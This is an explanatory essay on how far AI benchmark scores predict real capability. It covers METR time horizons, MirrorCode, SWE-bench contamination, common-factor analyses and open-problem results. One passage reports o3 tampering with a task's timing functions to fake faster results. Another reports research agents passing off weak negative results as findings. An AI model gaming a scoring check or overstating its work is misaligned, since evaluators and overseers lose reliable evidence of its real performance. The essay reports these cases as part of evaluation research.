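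In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

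A model with a horizon of 27 hours is far from able to replace a person for 27 hours. With b set to 1, it would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about seven hours, and a 14% chance on a 160-hour task.

METR's time horizon estimates are also uncertain. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a collection of only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The margin of error was often a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

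The human times are another source of error because METR averaged only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the length of the horizons.

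### Rebuilding a whole program

*MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, contains much longer tasks. A model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and biology.

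On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, and the new program must match the original's output exactly on every test. Epoch AI scores the solution in a separate environment without the original program, so a model cannot pass by running it.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours, though nobody timed an engineer on the task. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so even they don't count as solutions under the strict rule that every test must pass.

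At the launch, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

All the original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models recreated some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to recreate others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may therefore have contributed to the results, but it does not explain most of them.

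MirrorCode is a useful comparison because its tasks differ from coding puzzles mainly in length. The model has to design the structure of a whole program, but the requirements are still exact. If the bank's app already existed, a model could answer the question about refunds by entering one and seeing what happened. The success with gotree shows that models can now do some jobs that would take a person weeks, provided they can check every detail as they go.

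### Code that passes tests but needs more work

Hidden tests check what a program does. Software maintainers also care whether the code is understandable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and its own tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted to fix problems in real open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. But when METR's researchers read a selection of the changes, they judged that none could be accepted as it stood. A score based only on tests would have overstated how much of the work the model had finished.

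This was a small study of a model from early 2025, and the 38% figure had a margin of error of 19 percentage points. "Not ready" covers everything from a missing line of documentation to a serious design mistake. People's first drafts also often need changes before a project accepts them. The result is evidence that the tests missed something, but it doesn't show that the code was useless.

Another way to account for this hidden effort is to measure how long people take to finish the job with AI's help. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on only some tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. The models already scored high on coding tests, but the developers still had to write instructions, wait, and check or repair the results.

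That finding is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* refers to new data on how AI speeds up developers. Such trials also become harder to run as people come to depend on AI, because some may not want to do a task without it.

A later pilot avoided this difficulty by giving AI to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to shorten the running time of a program that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task with a numerical score, and it did not measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

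Researchers have studied software maintenance less. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on ageing scientific programs, many of them written by small university teams to support a single paper. Coding agents could update these programs and make them faster. Much of the researchers' work then shifted from writing code to checking that the results were still correct.

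### SWE-bench Verified wears out

Tests based on real software have some of the same faults as puzzles. SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability, and NVIDIA and others used it to test for transfer. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a cleaner version of an older test, after human reviewers had looked for unclear descriptions, overly specific tests, and correct solutions that the grading rejected.

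On 23 February 2026, OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). The cause is much the same as with LeetCode, since the problems and the programmers' fixes are public. In its deep research card a year earlier, OpenAI already considered the test contaminated because it was a published benchmark, yet it cited the model's 68% score as evidence that the model could carry out well-specified coding tasks.

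The hidden tests for puzzles are sometimes too weak, but tests for real software can also be too specific and reject good programs, which makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose a user reports that a search function crashes when the search box is empty. The programmer who fixes the crash makes the function return an empty list, and the test checks for that. A model that made the function display an error message instead would fail, although the user never said which behavior was right.

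Realistic tasks can also give a model more opportunities to cheat. When METR tested o3 before its release, one task was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In five of 24 runs, o3 successfully interfered with the scoring, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all its task attempts, and gave no credit when the cheating succeeded.

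Realistic tests still have an advantage over interview puzzles, because even a contaminated set of software problems requires a model to handle files, tools and a large body of code, none of which is part of a LeetCode problem. But a high score on either kind of test needs to be checked for leaked answers and faulty tests.

### Work without a fixed answer

AI companies can also observe how models do on their employees' own work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is far beyond the results of April 2025. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI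 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents were used more than before in several stages of research but rarely did high-level planning.

A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance was uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which is running models after training.

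A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours looks low beside METR's 27-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons in more detail at a stricter standard, 80% success. The horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate METR's figures from the models' scores on a general index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

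The gap has at least two possible explanations, and both could be true. METR's tasks may suit models unusually well because they are self-contained and have checkable answers, in which case the horizons overstate what models can do at work. Employees may also give agents the jobs they find most awkward, or leave out background that a colleague would already know, in which case the company figures understate what models could do with better instructions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that experts disagree about the gap.

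METR's results also depend on whether a computer can check the answer. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was somewhat uncertain. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary.

In its November update, METR added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to choosing what to work on than anything in a coding interview.

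Models are improving here as well. METR's staff rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The pace of improvement is much less certain than for coding, because every result depends on an expert's opinion. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

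## Do puzzle scores predict other abilities?

Experts have to grade tests of research judgement, and long software tasks are expensive to build. Coding puzzles would be a useful substitute if the models that do well on them also did well at most other tasks. The puzzles would not have to measure problem-solving directly to rank models correctly, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still ranks days correctly by temperature.

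The best defence of puzzle benchmarks is that their scores predict other abilities, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the correlation is 0.8. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so sharing a subject made only a modest difference.

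### Extracting a common factor

If most tests rank models in a similar order, a single number for each model can replace much of the table of scores. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find that number. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test:

1. Express each score as a distance above or below the average for that test.
2. Give each test a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores.
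3. Choose the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible between models, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. The totals are the first component.
4. Subtract what the first component explains and repeat the process on the remainder to find the second.

If two tests on the same scale have a correlation of r, the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation. That is 85% if r is 0.7 and 50% if the tests are unrelated. With 30 unrelated tests and a large sample, the first component would explain only about 3%.

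Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, applied this method to tests created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variation, and every test had a positive weight on it. The weight was 0.30 for GPQA, the science test, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. It was 0.29 for Aider polyglot, a set of short programming exercises that is the closest of the heavily weighted tests to a coding puzzle. Many scores were missing, so the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. This may have exaggerated the common factor, because the filled-in scores tend to follow the pattern of the others.

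Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method that does not require a full table. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, so about 80% of the possible scores were missing. They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should therefore score about 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, with 2.65, about 93%.

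The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages show that one number describes the existing data well, which is easier than predicting new results.

The capability number also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual tests. SWE-bench Verified predicted them less accurately than guessing the average time horizon for every model. Combining many flawed tests can therefore predict other abilities fairly well, even when some of those tests predict them poorly.

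### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look quite different, so a high puzzle score would be evidence about almost any task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. A high puzzle score would then be evidence only about other skills that developers had worked on.

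The two worlds produce similar tables of scores, but Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. This component gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks a model carries out with tools, and this had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is slight because the component was only borderline significant.

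Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Correlations can also be high simply because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose three old models score 20, 22 and 24 on a puzzle test and 24, 22 and 20 on a test of office work. Three new models score 80, 82 and 84 on the puzzles and 84, 82 and 80 on the office work. Across all six models the correlation is 0.99, but within each generation it is −1. The puzzle test correctly ranks the new models above the old ones at office work, but anyone who used it to choose among the new models would pick the one that is worst at office work.

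Developers can also break the pattern by training a model for one kind of test, as NVIDIA did with its small contest model. Past correlations are poor predictors of such a model's other abilities, because they come mostly from models trained more broadly.

### When a test stops ranking models

A test that once ranked models well stops doing so when they all score close to full marks. If a model has a 97% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between two such models' scores is almost five points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish a model that scores 95% from one that scores 99%.

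If two models have true success rates of 97% and 98%, a tester would need roughly 1,900 problems just to make the margin of error as small as the gap. Fewer would be enough if the models tend to fail the same problems. But adding problems does not correct for faulty ones. If 2% of the hidden tests reject correct programs, no honest solver can be expected to score above 98%, and differences near the top may reflect the faults.

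In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a test with a steep curve saturates soonest, because a small gain in capability takes a model from low scores to high ones. Epoch AI notes that tests with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range. The leading models already score near the maximum on coding-interview problems, so their ranking on LiveCodeBench, for example, is of little use for predicting anything else.

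### A reasoning test with little specialist knowledge

A direct way to check the defence is to compare coding scores with scores on a reasoning test unrelated to code. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 original problems and three variations on each. The problems require only school-level knowledge. In one, the solver uses 15 clues to work out the possible ages of a person in a queue. In others, the solver must find the best strategy or follow rules that contradict common sense.

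The researchers tested 26 models, the newest from early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 62.8%. Three of the models also appeared in the 2025 results for LiveCodeBench Pro:

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | General365 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 16.9% | 44.4% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, but that is weak support for the defence. Three models would finish in the same order by luck one time in six, and on the easy contest problems o3-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps also differ. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 28 points apart on the contest problems but only 2.3 apart on General365, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

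Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than expected at repairing software, scored 48.6% on General365 and ranked 18th of 26 models. Its exact rank means little, because the models ranked 17th to 21st scored within a percentage point of each other. But it scored well below the leaders, so its strength at one kind of coding did not put it near the top in general reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject. But they discarded problems that leading models solved easily, which weakens that argument because the remaining ones were bound to produce lower scores. A mathematics test built the same way would also have produced low scores. The filter affects the ranking of models less, although it may have disadvantaged the models they used for filtering.

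The differences between categories are more informative. Scores were about ten points below the overall average on problems with misleading information or counterintuitive rules, and on problems about finding the best strategy. A solver that relies on what is usually true would struggle with misleading or counterintuitive problems, just as it would if it used a sliding window on negative numbers.

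### Open problems in algorithms

AI systems have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. This evidence of problem-solving does not depend on puzzle scores, and some of the problems concern algorithms, the subject of coding interviews. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

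Both concern linear programming, the task of finding the best value of something, such as a bakery's profit, within limits such as the supply of flour and oven time. The choices that respect all the limits form a flat-sided solid, usually in many dimensions, and if a best choice exists, one is normally at a corner. The simplex method, a classic way to solve these problems, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one.

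In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether a solid with n sides in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, which is exactly the limit. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid whose two farthest corners were about 5% farther apart than the limit. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n² × d, is always enough.

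OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing a family of solids in which the number of edges needed eventually exceeds any polynomial. The proof was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. So no version of the simplex method that only walks from corner to corner can be efficient on every problem. Huiberts considers the practical effect limited because the solids have an astronomical number of dimensions and real simplex programs use tricks, such as slightly changing the limits, that the conjecture does not cover.

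The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Mathematicians had known how to solve these problems in polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. A bakery that listed its prices to 1,000 decimal places might need many more steps than one that rounded to the nearest penny. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, although each multiplication still takes longer when the numbers are longer. Given the Hirsch result, the new algorithm cannot simply walk along the edges.

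Specialists had tried hard to solve these problems. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. His second such project was on the sunflower conjecture, about patterns of overlap among sets, which OpenAI's release also settled. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proved a polynomial limit only for an easier version of the Hirsch question, in which a path may leave the edges and cut through the solid.

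A month before the Hirsch result, OpenAI's models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Trying every combination of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, the time they need must still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers believed this, and hundreds of papers had assumed it, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. A model that only repeated the literature would have been more likely to accept the hypothesis.

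OpenAI has not revealed what prompt produced the Hirsch proof, how much computing it took or how much people steered the model, as Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. The proof therefore doesn't show how well the model works without help or how often it fails on problems of similar difficulty.

### Unpublished physics calculations

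A test with a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often a system fails. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations whose answers could be checked but not guessed. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and no hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

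The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The researchers ran each model only once, and with 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

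Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because a physicist can solve them by adapting known techniques. One was based on a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asked for the answer in four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong. Astra recognised what had to change. Altered problems like this one separate recalling a solution from understanding when its method applies.

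Memory still helped a great deal. Astra solved 46 of the problems without web search, although many required detailed formulas from research papers. The researchers conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also cannot rule out leaked answers, because some of the physicists used AI tools while preparing their problems.

The proofs and the physics results refute the claim that AI systems can only repeat known solutions. Nobody had published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for a model to copy, and a few leaked answers could hardly account for 49 correct calculations. But these results don't make LeetCode a good test. It can help predict such achievements only if models capable of them score differently from models that aren't, and nearly every recent model scores highly on it. On the physics problems, by contrast, the five models'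 scores ranged from 42% to 98%.

### Are checkable tasks a special case?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones, in which the solver also has to decide what to investigate and what would count as an answer. If they are right, puzzle scores could keep predicting performance on other checkable tasks while becoming a worse guide to performance on open-ended ones.

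Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from an experiment they ran with others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agent had written as they would a conference submission.

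The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures.

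A coding puzzle requires none of these skills, because its statement specifies what counts as an answer. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where someone must choose a theory and ask a good question about it before there is a calculation with a checkable answer. In their experience, agents also struggle to switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify this and that other physicists' experiences may differ.

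The common factor does not resolve this objection, because almost all the tests behind it have fixed answers or automatic graders. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes Epoch AI's index as measuring a propensity to score highly across benchmarks. That propensity may differ from capability itself, and it could keep rising even if performance on open-ended work did not improve as quickly.

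The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Two projects graded at one point in time cannot show a trend. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. METR's less formal ratings suggest that models are getting better at designing experiments, but they don't show how quickly.

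The two kinds of task are also hard to separate. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, when it could not find login details it had stored. The job was long and messy, but the store's decision was a clear test of success. The Hirsch conjecture was similar in that a computer could check the finished proof but could not show the model how to find it. Both successes are compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view, because people had chosen the goal and had a definite way to tell when the system had reached it.

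Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The case for a growing gap will be stronger if those models' papers are still far below the conference standard while their scores on checkable tasks keep rising, and much weaker if reviewers begin to accept the papers.
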